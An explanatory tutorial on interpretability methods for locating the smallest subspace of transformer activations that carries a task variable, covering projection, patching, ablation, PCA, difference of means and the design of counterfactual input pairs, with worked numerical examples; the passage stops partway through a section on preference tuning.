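# Finding the smallest subspace of a model's activations that carries a variable

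## What it means for a few directions to carry a variable

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers that later layers use. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, each layer computes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small (2019) and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B (2023). Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers search these vectors for the variables a task depends on, such as whether a review is positive or when a person was born. They often conclude that a few directions in the space of these vectors carry the variable.

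When one direction carries a variable, a monitor can check one number per token instead of thousands. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can shift the vector along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions of probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a network's internal vectors, both for this kind of steering and for measurement. A small subspace also makes a mechanism easier to describe, because one can say which layer writes the variable and which later layer responds to it.

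The search assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that much of the literature treats it as a working assumption that justifies linear tools. The strong form, that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction holds the day, but a search for subspaces could still find the circle because it fits inside a two-dimensional subspace. The weak form, that some features lie along directions, is hard to refute. The hypothesis remains an assumption here, so a failed search may only mean that the variable has some other shape.

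### Directions, subspaces and projection

An activation, or state, is the vector *h* that a network computes at one layer and one token position. Most work on subspaces in transformers concerns the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The site is the layer and the position, or set of positions, where a researcher reads or changes the activation.

A direction is a unit vector *v*, and the number $v^\top h$ measures how far the activation extends along it. A single neuron is the special case in which *v* has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. A subspace consists of all combinations of a few chosen vectors, and its rank is its number of dimensions. To write down a subspace of rank *k*, take *k* perpendicular unit vectors and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix *P*. The product $P^\top h$ then gives the activation's *k* coordinates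 in the subspace, and

$$PP^\top h$$

is the part of the activation that lies in it. For example, let *h* = (2, 1) and let *P* have the single column (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the part inside the subspace is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. If *P* has several columns, rotating them within the subspace leaves $PP^\top$ unchanged. An experiment that depends only on the projection can therefore identify a subspace, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes inside it.

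### Ablation and patching

Two operations test whether a subspace matters. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. A researcher can set that part to zero or to its average $\bar h$ over the inputs:

$$h \rightarrow h - PP^\top h \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \rightarrow h - PP^\top (h - \bar h).$$

Zeroing a set of coordinates and removing only their variation can give opposite results. A few coordinates of the residual stream hold huge, nearly constant values on every token, and zeroing them destroys the model's performance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) removed the variation along what appear to be the same coordinates in GPT-2 but kept the mean, and saw no harm. Quemy attributes this to the network relying on the constant as a fixed bias and making little use of the fluctuation around it.

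Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the part in the subspace with its value from another run. The researcher runs the model on a base input and on a source input, which give the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen site. The base run then continues from

$$h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. When *P* spans the whole space, $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix and the formula returns $h_s$. This case is whole-state patching, which involves no choice of directions and no learning. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that all the methods ranked in CausalGym, a benchmark for locating variables inside language models, use this formula and differ only in how they choose *P*. One of them, distributed alignment search, learns *P* from the effects of the patches.

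*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) uses a small network to show that the directions need not be neurons. The network receives two bits and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, the hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the output stays "false". It would have changed to "true" if the first neuron carried the first bit. In this network, the first bit is carried by the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is at an angle to both neurons. Patching along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the output changes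 to "true".

In theory, individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream should have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they have some, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser used in training. Neurons are therefore reasonable candidates to test, but they may not line up with the variable.

### Measuring the effect

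A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of one answer minus the score of another, and it equals the log of the odds between them. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a difference of 0 means even odds. Tanyel and Ayvaz subtract the score of the base's answer from the score of the source's answer. The total effect is the change in this difference when the whole input switches from base to source. It serves as the unit, so a patch that moves the logit difference half as far has an effect of 0.5.

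Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is instead the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that a causal model of the task predicts. The causal model is a small program with named variables. The researcher writes it and works out which answer it gives when one variable takes its value from the source. IIA records only whether the network gives that answer, so a patch that moves the logit difference from −3 to 0.1 counts as much as one that moves it from −3 to 10. The score also depends on the mix of inputs, since a patch that does nothing succeeds on every pair for which the causal model predicts no change.

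### Three meanings of "carries"

Papers say that a subspace carries task-relevant variance, or simply carries a variable, in three different senses:

- **Variance:** the activations vary a great deal within the subspace. Principal components, the orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the variance lies along each, measure this without any reference to the task.
- **Decodability:** a probe can recover the variable from the coordinates $P^\top h$.
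- **Use:** the model's output depends on the part of the activation in the subspace, so that ablating or patching it changes the answer.

Only the claim about use concerns what the model does with the activations. The other two describe the activations themselves, so they would still be true even if no later layer used the subspace.

A constructed example separates variance from use. Let the state be (*x*, *y*), where *x* has mean 0 and variance 100, *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two are independent. Let the output, a logit difference, be 3*y*. The variance of *y* is 1, so the first principal component is the *x* axis and holds 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. Now patch a base state of (12, −1) from a source state of (−5, +1):

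| Operation on the base state | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (12, −1) | −3 |
| Patch along *x* | (−5, −1) | −3 |
| Patch along *y* | (12, +1) | +3 |
| Patch the whole state | (−5, +1) | +3 |
| Set *x* to its mean | (0, −1) | −3 |
| Set *y* to its mean | (12, 0) | 0 |

The direction with 1% of the variance produces the entire effect of 6, even though the other direction has 99% of the variance.

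A variable can be decodable from a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose we add a third coordinate, *w* = *y*/10, and leave the output at 3*y*. A probe that multiplies *w* by ten recovers *y* exactly on every input, including those outside its training set. Patching *w* still doesn't change the output, because no later part of the network uses *w*.

For small changes in any network, the effect of patching along one direction is approximately the difference between the two runs along that direction, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a unit change. In the table's example, the response to *x* is 0, so patching *x* has no effect, while patching *y* has an effect of 2 × 3 = 6. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives two corresponding necessary conditions for an effect: the value along the direction must differ between the two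 inputs, and changing that value must be able to alter the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) writes importance as variance times sensitivity, of which principal components capture only the variance.

Trained models contain directions like *x*. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the first principal component holds over 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Its share is about 4 to 5% in untrained copies of the same network, so the concentration comes from training and would be easy to mistake for a sign of importance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the constructed example, a search in Llama-2-7B for the direction that holds a person's birth year. The best direction from its regularised probes has a variance of 3.83, while the top principal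 component, which that direction barely overlaps with, has a variance of 25,570. Patching along the birth-year direction roughly halves the error between the decade the model predicts and the source person's decade, so the direction affects the prediction but does not fully control it.

A model can, however, use its high-variance directions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports an example in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Patching the 64 highest-variance directions out of 192, halfway through the network, transferred 85 to 95% of the achievable effect in every pair of datasets but one. Patching 64 random directions transferred 6 to 35%. A researcher has to run the intervention to find out whether a model uses its high-variance directions.

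In trained models too, a probe can decode a variable from directions that have little effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the relevant variable on held-out data with about a tenth of the error of their best regularised probe, yet interventions along its directions hardly moved the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into learned features and ablated three kinds of feature set, measuring the output as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Ablating features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's sensitivity flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1%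 for random features. The gap between the first two sets was smaller in their held-out check, at 12% against 8.5%, so features that ranked high only for the probe had a smaller effect there but still had some.

### Why "lowest-dimensional" needs a context

In the constructed example, the smallest subspace that carries *y* has one dimension. This number depends on the inputs, since it would be zero if every input had *y* = +1 and there were no effect to carry. The dependence is stronger in a real network. For a single pair of inputs, one direction always suffices, whatever the variable, because if *v* points along the difference $h_s - h_b$, patching along *v* reproduces the whole source state. For *n* pairs, *n* dimensions are always enough. We therefore learn little from a low rank unless the same subspace works on many pairs, including pairs that weren't used to choose it.

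Quemy's measurements show how much the other choices matter. They test how many of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's final state must be kept to limit the increase in perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. Limiting the increase to 5% took about 640 dimensions, compared with 384 for 15% and 256 for 50%. The curve declined smoothly between these points, with no bend to mark a natural dimension. At a tolerance of 15%, the rest of the network needed about 256 dimensions of the first layer's output and about 384 from layer 3 onwards. Individual tokens differed even more, since 8 dimensions were enough for 34% of them and 39% needed more than 128.

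Different interventions on a subspace can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. At GPT-2's final layer, two directions account for 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did not hurt the model's performance. Keeping only the top 32 principal components, which account for 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Removing a subspace tests whether the model can do without it when the rest of the activation is intact, while keeping only the subspace tests whether it is enough alone. Patching is a narrower test than either because it changes only what differs between two inputs.

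The output under study matters for the same reason. GPT-2's full prediction needs hundreds of dimensions, but choosing between two given answers may need far fewer. A well-defined claim therefore fixes the site *S*, the inputs *D*, the operation *O* and the tolerated loss *τ*, with the loss *L* measured on a named output:

$$k^* = \min \{\, \operatorname{rank}(P) : L(P;\, S, D, O) \le \tau \,\}.$$

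Any measured value of *k*\* is an upper bound. Finding a subspace that meets the tolerance proves that its rank is enough on those inputs, but failing to find one at a lower rank may only mean that the search missed it.

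## Choosing the variable, the input pairs and the site

A search for a subspace starts with a causal model of the task, in which the variable is one step between the input and the answer. In column addition, the variable could be the carry that enters the tens column. No carry enters it in 1234 + 4321 = 5555. If one did, and the input digits stayed the same, the answer would be 5565, which is what the network should output after a successful patch.

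The carry has to come from a source input in which it has the other value. Two such sources are 1238 + 4327 = 5565, where the units column again gives a 5 but now passes on a carry, and 2048 + 3007 = 5055. The causal model predicts 5565 for the base with either source. The first source's own answer is also 5565, so copying its entire state into the base run should produce the predicted answer. Copying the entire state from the second source would give 5055, and only a patch that isolates the carry gives 5565. Pairs like the second test a subspace more strictly, but they rule out whole-state patching as a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers expect whole-state patching to fail on such pairs.

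MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts a variable as localised when changing it in the causal model has the same effect as patching the corresponding part of the network. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB also pairs each original input with a fixed counterfactual input, so that scores from different methods are comparable.

A search can fail even with carefully chosen pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry with 1,024 training pairs of four-digit problems. The pairs kept the preceding output digit and the carry leaving the column fixed, so the predicted answer differed from the original in one digit. The best subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and patching them gave the exact predicted answer on only 1 of 64 held-out pairs in one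 version of the model and 8 of 64 in another. The model may not compute the carry as a separate variable, or it may store the carry at a site or in a shape that the search didn't cover.

### Pairs that differ in one variable

Suppose the variable is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. CausalGym's tasks for this contain pairs such as "senators" and "minister", which differ in the noun as well as its number. A subspace that separates the two inputs could carry the number, the identity of the noun, or both. Pairing "senators" with "senator" instead changes only the number.

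Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the six number-agreement tasks in this way. They also built control pairs that change only the noun, not its number, and on average these moved the output by 0.00 of the total effect. The confound therefore hardly affected the output, but it still matters for any method that uses only the activations. If changing the number moves the state by 1 along one axis and changing the noun moves it by 5 along another, the noun accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared difference. Even the repaired pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

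Patching also restricts which input pairs can be used. For interventions on single tokens, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of how vision-language models judge whether content is safe, uses only text pairs of equal length that differ at exactly one position. The model must also tell the safe input from the unsafe one, which the study checks separately for each model. This avoids looking for the cause of a distinction that the model doesn't make, but it limits the results to inputs that the model handles correctly.

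Exact pairs are often impossible to build from images, since a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses approximate pairs instead. For example, it matches the model's vectors for a set of 2s one to one with its vectors for a set of 3s, making the total distance between paired vectors as small as possible. This assumes that distance between vectors reflects similarity in everything except the digit.

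It is less clear how much the pairing contributes to training. A set of counterfactual pairs supplies a source for each base and the answer that the patched model should give. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) separates the two and finds that the choice of source contributes little on its own. This finding is about learning the subspace. Test pairs still need to isolate the variable; otherwise, a patch could succeed because of something else that differs between the inputs.

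### Mirrored pairs and new test inputs

The mirror of a pair is the same pair with base and source exchanged. Including both helps reveal patches that push towards the same answer whatever the source is. For example, if a patch always adds 2 to the logit of "terrible" and doesn't change the logit of "great", its effect is +2 when the source review is negative and −2 when it is positive, so the average over mirrored pairs is 0. If all the sources were negative, the average would be +2 and the patch would look successful.

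The average can still hide an imbalance. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction at the verb of a movie review. The effect was 0.86 of the total effect when averaged over all pairs and three training runs, but only 0.03 in the first run on the half of the pairs with a positive source. The two halves are therefore worth reporting separately. A pair and its mirror count as one observation when estimating uncertainty, since they contain the same two sentences.

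Test inputs should use words and sentence templates that were absent from training. New words remove effects specific to the training words but not effects shared by every sentence in the template, so new templates are a harder test. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions for sentiment on a movie-review template and patched them in other templates. The median effect was 0.83 of the total effect, compared with 3.35 on held-out pairs when training and test used the same template. (The effect of a learned direction can exceed the total effect.) Overlap between training and test pairs is easy to miss in small datasets. In three of Tanyel and Ayvaz's grammatical tasks, 5 to 8 of the 50 test pairs also occurred in training.

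The format of the answers needs the same check, with patching tested in both directions because the results can differ. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, patching from a question with digit labels into one with the original labels moved the answer to the source's position on 92.4 to 95.8% of pairs. In the opposite direction, it did so on 45.3 to 49.3% of pairs, even though the model answered 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly.

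### The total effect, and sites that reproduce it

Write $o_y$ for the logit of answer *y*, and let $y_b$ and $y_s$ be the answers that belong to the base input $x_b$ and the source input $x_s$. The logit difference and the total effect are

$$z = o_{y_s} - o_{y_b}, \qquad T = z(x_s) - z(x_b).$$

If the model scores the base's answer 3 higher than the source's on the base input, and the source's answer 2 higher than the base's on the source input, *z* rises from −3 to 2, so *T* is 5. Measuring *T* takes two ordinary runs of the model, without patching.

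At some sites, whole-state patching must give exactly *T*. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut and define two kinds. The first is all positions of one layer, provided that the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding. The second is the readout, the last layer's output at the last position, from which the model computes its next-token scores. In both cases, the rest of the computation depends on the input only through the patched states, so replacing them with the source run's states reproduces the source run's output.

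A partial cut covers only part of a layer, such as one position, so the output still depends on the base input through the other positions. In one example, the base input was the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source input replaced "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the position of either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

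Patching a partial cut can also overshoot the total effect, *T*. Let *z* = 3*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are values at two positions, and let both rise from 0 to 1 between base and source. Then *T* is 2, but patching *a* alone has an effect of 3, or 150% of *T*, because *b* stays at 0 and subtracts nothing. Something similar happens in Pythia-410m, where Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at the adjective and the verb of sentiment prompts and restored 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals were at least 104%, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. In the six other models they tested, the highest value after the first layer was between 98.3% and 100.0%. The right reference for a subspace at a partial cut is therefore the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, not *T*.

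The gap is largest in an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small. Their prompts have the form "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source exchanges the two names in the first sentence. The correct answer is Mary in both, so switching the whole input should change little. But GPT-2 small passes a signal to the last position about whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching the whole residual stream at that position after layer 8 combines the source's signal with the base's order of names, and the preference for Mary falls by 123.6% on average. A logit difference of 3.5 in favor of Mary, about the average for these prompts, would become roughly 0.8 in favor of John. Since *T* should be small here, it is useless as a unit, so Makelov and colleagues divide by the base run's logit difference instead.

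### Locating the variable

To find where a variable is available, a researcher patches the whole state at one layer and position at a time. Tang, Jiang and colleagues did this in Llama-3-8B (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026). Their prompts gave twelve examples of a relation, such as country to capital, followed by a query. In the corrupted prompts, the examples no longer followed one relation. Copying the query token's state from the clean run into the corrupted run had almost no effect at layers 0 to 14, a visible effect at layers 15 to 20, and an effect that rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30 for their subspace. Patching the whole state there raised accuracy from 40.0% to 65.5%, compared with 66.0% on the clean prompt.

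The late part of such a curve is less informative than it looks. If the patched token is the last one, its state after the final layer fully determines the output, so patching it must restore the clean output in any model and on any task. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so near-complete recovery at layer 30 is unsurprising. The layer where an effect first appears is more informative, but only about that position, since the variable may have been at an earlier token in earlier layers.

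Tanyel and Ayvaz traced a variable as it moved between token positions in Pythia-1b, using sentences that begin "No farmer that…" or "The farmer that…" and continue with "any" or "some". Whole-state patching had its largest effect at the first word up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9 onwards. Patching only the main verb would have missed the earlier positions.

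We learn little from a subspace fitted at a site where the model has not yet computed the variable. At tokens before the first difference between the inputs, the two runs have identical states, so patching has no effect. From that difference on, the states may differ without containing the variable. For instance, after the first layer a network might hold the digits of the numbers being added but not yet the carry. A probe could still predict the carry from those digits, and patching a subspace learned for its effect on the output could still change the output, so neither result would show that the carry was present at that site.

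A weak effect at one site doesn't prove that the variable is absent, because the effect may appear only when two positions are patched together. Tanyel and Ayvaz check for this by patching two positions together and subtracting the effect of patching one of them alone. If each position has an effect of 0 alone but the pair has an effect of 1, each adds 1 when the other is also patched. This seldom mattered much in their six small models. Where patching a second position raised the measured effect, the median increase was 0.002 of *T*.

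Misaligned tokens can distort these measurements too. The two sentences may split into different numbers of tokens, so the same word has a different index in each. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code passed the two sets of positions in swapped order, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. In the models they re-ran, correcting the order raised the score of one simple method, the difference between class averages, from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%.

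### Which part of a layer

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. They all add their outputs to the residual stream. A patch to the residual stream therefore covers what a position has accumulated so far, while a patch to one component's output covers only what that component contributes.

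| Site | Size in GPT-2 small | What whole-state patching replaces | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | Everything accumulated at the position so far | Doesn't show which component wrote the variable |
| Output of one attention head | 64 | One head's contribution | Other heads may contribute the same signal |
| Hidden layer of an MLP block | 3,072 | One block's contribution | Later layers can't read most directions |

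The MLP's hidden layer is a limited site because it has more dimensions than the block's output. The matrix that turns the hidden values into that output has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Using the name-order prompts, Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole residual stream at layer 8 changed the model's answer on 54.8% of pairs. Patching the MLP's whole hidden layer at layer 8 changed none and slightly strengthened the correct answer. A learned direction in the hidden layer can still change the output by combining a direction that the output matrix ignores with one that is normally inactive.

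The residual stream is the safer place to start. A head or an MLP block is a sensible site once the question is which component writes the variable. A partial effect is normal when patching a single component. In GPT-2 small, for example, four heads in layers 7 and 8 together pass on the name-order signal, so patching one of them may change the logit difference without changing the answer.

### What to record before learning a subspace

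Before fitting anything, a researcher should write down:

- the causal model, and the answer it predicts for each pair
- the rule for leaving pairs out, and the number of independent pairs that remain
- the exact model version, the prompt format and the token index of each patched state
- the total effect, with its uncertainty
- the effect of whole-state patching at every candidate site, in both directions of each pair.

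These measurements can reveal that an experiment is broken. Input to Gemma-2-9B should start with a special token. When it was missing, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured total effects of −15.2 and −14.6 on two tasks with sentences like the one about Mary and John, because the model named the wrong person. With the token, the total effect was between 10.7 and 12.9. They kept only tasks with at least 20 independent pairs and a total effect reliably above zero, a rule that doesn't depend on any trained direction. The model version matters because published weights can change. The weights of the two smallest Pythia models were replaced at their public address in February 2026, so the scores CausalGym had published for them can no longer serve as a check.

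## Finding and ablating principal components

Once researchers have chosen a site, the easiest way to find a candidate subspace is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA doesn't require labels or patching. The model may not use a direction just because it has high variance, so researchers then test each candidate by running the model with it kept or removed.

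### The procedure

1. Run the model on *n* inputs, record the activation at the site each time, and stack these states as the rows of a matrix.
2. Subtract the average state $\bar h$ from every row. Call the result *X*.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $X = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of *V* are the principal directions, and the variance along the *i*-th is $\sigma_i^2/n$, where $\sigma_i$ is the *i*-th diagonal entry of Σ.
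4. Take the first *k* columns of *V* as *P*, and run the model on new inputs with the state changed in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: } h \rightarrow \bar h + PP^\top (h - \bar h) \qquad \text{remove: } h \rightarrow h - PP^\top (h - \bar h).$$

5. Repeat for larger *k* and plot task performance against *k*, with a second curve for *k* random directions.

For example, take the four states (5, 2), (1, 0), (5, 0) and (1, 2). Their average is (3, 1). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first component is the first axis, with 80% of the variance. Keeping only that component turns (5, 2) into (5, 1), and removing it turns (5, 2) into (3, 2).

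If step 2 is skipped and the average state is large, the first direction mostly points from zero towards the average, which is the same for every input. Other preparation also changes the result. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled the states of all tokens and layers and scaled each state to length 1 before centring, which discards differences in size. Thirty components then accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance in a space of about 5,000 dimensions.

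The score on the vertical axis determines whether the curve measures how well the variable can be decoded or whether the network uses it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) kept between 4 and 2,048 components of Qwen3-1.7B's states and fitted a probe to each reduced version. The probe had to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process. A curve of probe scores like this measures decodability. To measure use, the researcher has to put the reduced state back into the network and run the remaining layers.

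### The choice of matrix

The directions the decomposition returns depend on the rows of the matrix. In the earlier example, the state is (*x*, *y*), where *x* has variance 100, *y* is +1 or −1, and the output is 3*y*.

| Matrix | First direction in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | *x* | Variation unrelated to the task comes first |
| Average activation of each class | *y* | Averages over few inputs still contain some *x* |
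| Differences within pairs that share *x* | *y* | Anything else that differs within the pairs comes in too |
| Differences within pairs with unrelated *x* | *x* | Same as for all activations |
| Cross-covariance with the output | *y* | Directions can correlate with the output without affecting it |

Using class averages limits the rank of the subspace that can be found. For example, the averages for the seven days of the week span at most six dimensions after centring, regardless of how the model stores the days.

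If every row is a paired difference, such as the plural state minus the singular state, centring in step 2 deletes the signal, because the signal is the average of the rows. In the example, each row would be (0, 2), and centring would leave only zeros. A researcher can either skip the centring or also include each pair in reverse order, which makes the average zero. Translations are a natural source of pairs because they change the language and keep the content. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses pairs of translated maths problems and measures how much of the differences a rank-10 subspace captures, both on held-out problems and on a second collection.

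The cross-covariance matrix brings in the output *o*, such as a logit difference or a vector of several logits:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(o_i - \bar o)^\top.$$

The left singular vectors of *C* are the directions that vary together with the output, and there are at most as many of them as there are outputs. In the example, *C* is (0, 3), so *x* drops out despite its variance. However, *C* still measures only correlation. If we add a coordinate *w* = 10*y* that no later layer uses, *C* becomes (0, 3, 30). The direction then lies almost entirely along *w*, although patching along it would still change the output through its small *y* component.

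The subspace can also be built without activations, from the fixed vectors that a transformer multiplies with its final state to compute each token's logit. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, take the subspace spanned by the vectors for a task's answer labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and project each attention head's output onto it. Heads whose output has a large projection help the model recognise which labels are possible, and heads whose projection points towards the correct label help it choose. This subspace suits sites near the output, since earlier layers may represent the same answer along other directions.

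Methods that use labels or outputs generally do better than PCA, which uses only the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that PCA did worse than most baselines in recent benchmarks for steering models and detecting concepts. PCA can do better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions at a time, at locating a variable, but it generally does worse than simple supervised methods. The survey also notes that PCA's directions must be perpendicular, while the features a network uses may overlap.

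### The difference of means

For a variable with two values, the one-dimensional version of all this is the difference of means,

$$v \propto \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average states of the two classes. The centred class averages lie on this line. The average of the paired differences is the same vector when each pair has one input from each class. The cross-covariance with a label of 0 or 1 also gives it, because that covariance equals $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where *p* is the share of inputs with label 1.

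The estimate can be poor when the classes differ in other ways. With 25 unmatched inputs per class in the example, the average of *x* has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2 in each class. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is larger than the true gap of 2 along *y*. It takes 10,000 inputs per class to reduce this to 0.14, whereas a single pair with the same *x* gives the direction exactly.

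With good data, the method can be hard to beat. In CausalGym, it performed nearly as well as whole-state patching once Tanyel and Ayvaz had aligned the tokens correctly.

### What to put in place of the removed part

A researcher can ablate a component by replacing its value with zero, its average over inputs, or a value resampled from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a network to treat it as neutral. The paper also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

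A common scale for these choices comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Let *a* be the value along a direction on one input, *a*′ the value on a partner input of the opposite class, and *m* the midpoint between them. Writing the value *v* into the state gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the state as it was, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 inserts the opposite class. Suppose *a* = 4 and *a*′ = 2, so *m* = 3. Replacing the value with zero then gives a dose of −3, far beyond the opposite class's −1. Replacing it with an overall average of 3.5 gives 0.5, which removes half of the difference between the classes. A resampled value could be 4, which changes nothing, or 2, which reverses the class. Three researchers who each chose a different replacement could therefore ablate the same direction on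 the same input and disagree about its importance.

The choice between replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their average matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tests, using each method in turn. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with near-perfect correlations have average activations close to zero, so the two methods are nearly the same, while GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

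The average is the natural replacement for principal components because they describe variation around it. But when a variable takes only discrete values, the average may never occur on a real input. For example, if *y* is always +1 or −1 and averages 0, later layers may respond to the 0 in unusual ways. Resampling avoids this but adds noise. Zeroing is a cruder test of what happens when a part is switched off completely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it for that reason in a study of attention heads, where replacement by the mean often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

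### Keeping and removing give different dimensions

Keeping only *k* components tests whether they are sufficient, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. Either test can give a smaller minimum *k* than the other. Suppose the model adds two independent numbers, each stored along its own component. Removing one component breaks the task, so the removal test gives 1, but the model needs both components to add, so the keep-only test gives 2. If the state instead holds two copies of one variable and later layers can use either, keeping one copy is enough, and the task fails only when both are removed. The keep-only test then gives 1 and the removal test gives 2.

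PCA works well in the simplest case of copying, where two copies always vary together. Their shared direction forms one component, so removing it removes both. The ablation misses copies at other token positions and copies that a later layer writes afterward. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found a gap between sufficiency and necessity in Mamba-130M, a language model that is not a transformer. Patching the whole state near the end of the network recovered 97.5% of the effect on one task and 98.4% on another. But removing a low-rank subspace, either a probe's direction or up to 32 principal components, never broke the task.

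The tests can also agree. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examined models that had to name the position where researchers had inserted a concept, and applied the method to the leading directions of a weight matrix instead of activations. Removing five of these directions hurt performance about as much as removing the whole term they belong to, while removing all the others hurt it much less. The five directions were therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for that term's contribution.

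Keep-only results are especially sensitive to the replacement value because it fills most of the state. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports figures for circuits, which are sets of model components, and the same reasoning applies to them. Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything else and in 3% when resampled values did. Zeroing makes the circuit look better because it also removes the components that lower the answer's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

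Removing a subspace may leave the variable present elsewhere in the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* removed the estimated language subspaces from each layer's activations and found that a probe trained afterward could still decode the language. A probe trained before the removal failed, but it also failed when the removed directions had been fitted without language labels. The failure of a probe trained before the removal is therefore weak evidence that the subspace encoded the language.

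### Four components and preference tuning

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports a low-rank result from a keep-only test across two models. Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version have the same architecture, so a state from one can be copied into the other. The test used 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked one response in each pair as better. The margin was the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying a layer's states from the Instruct model into the base model raised this margin, mainly in the middle layers, while copying in the opposite direction had little effect.

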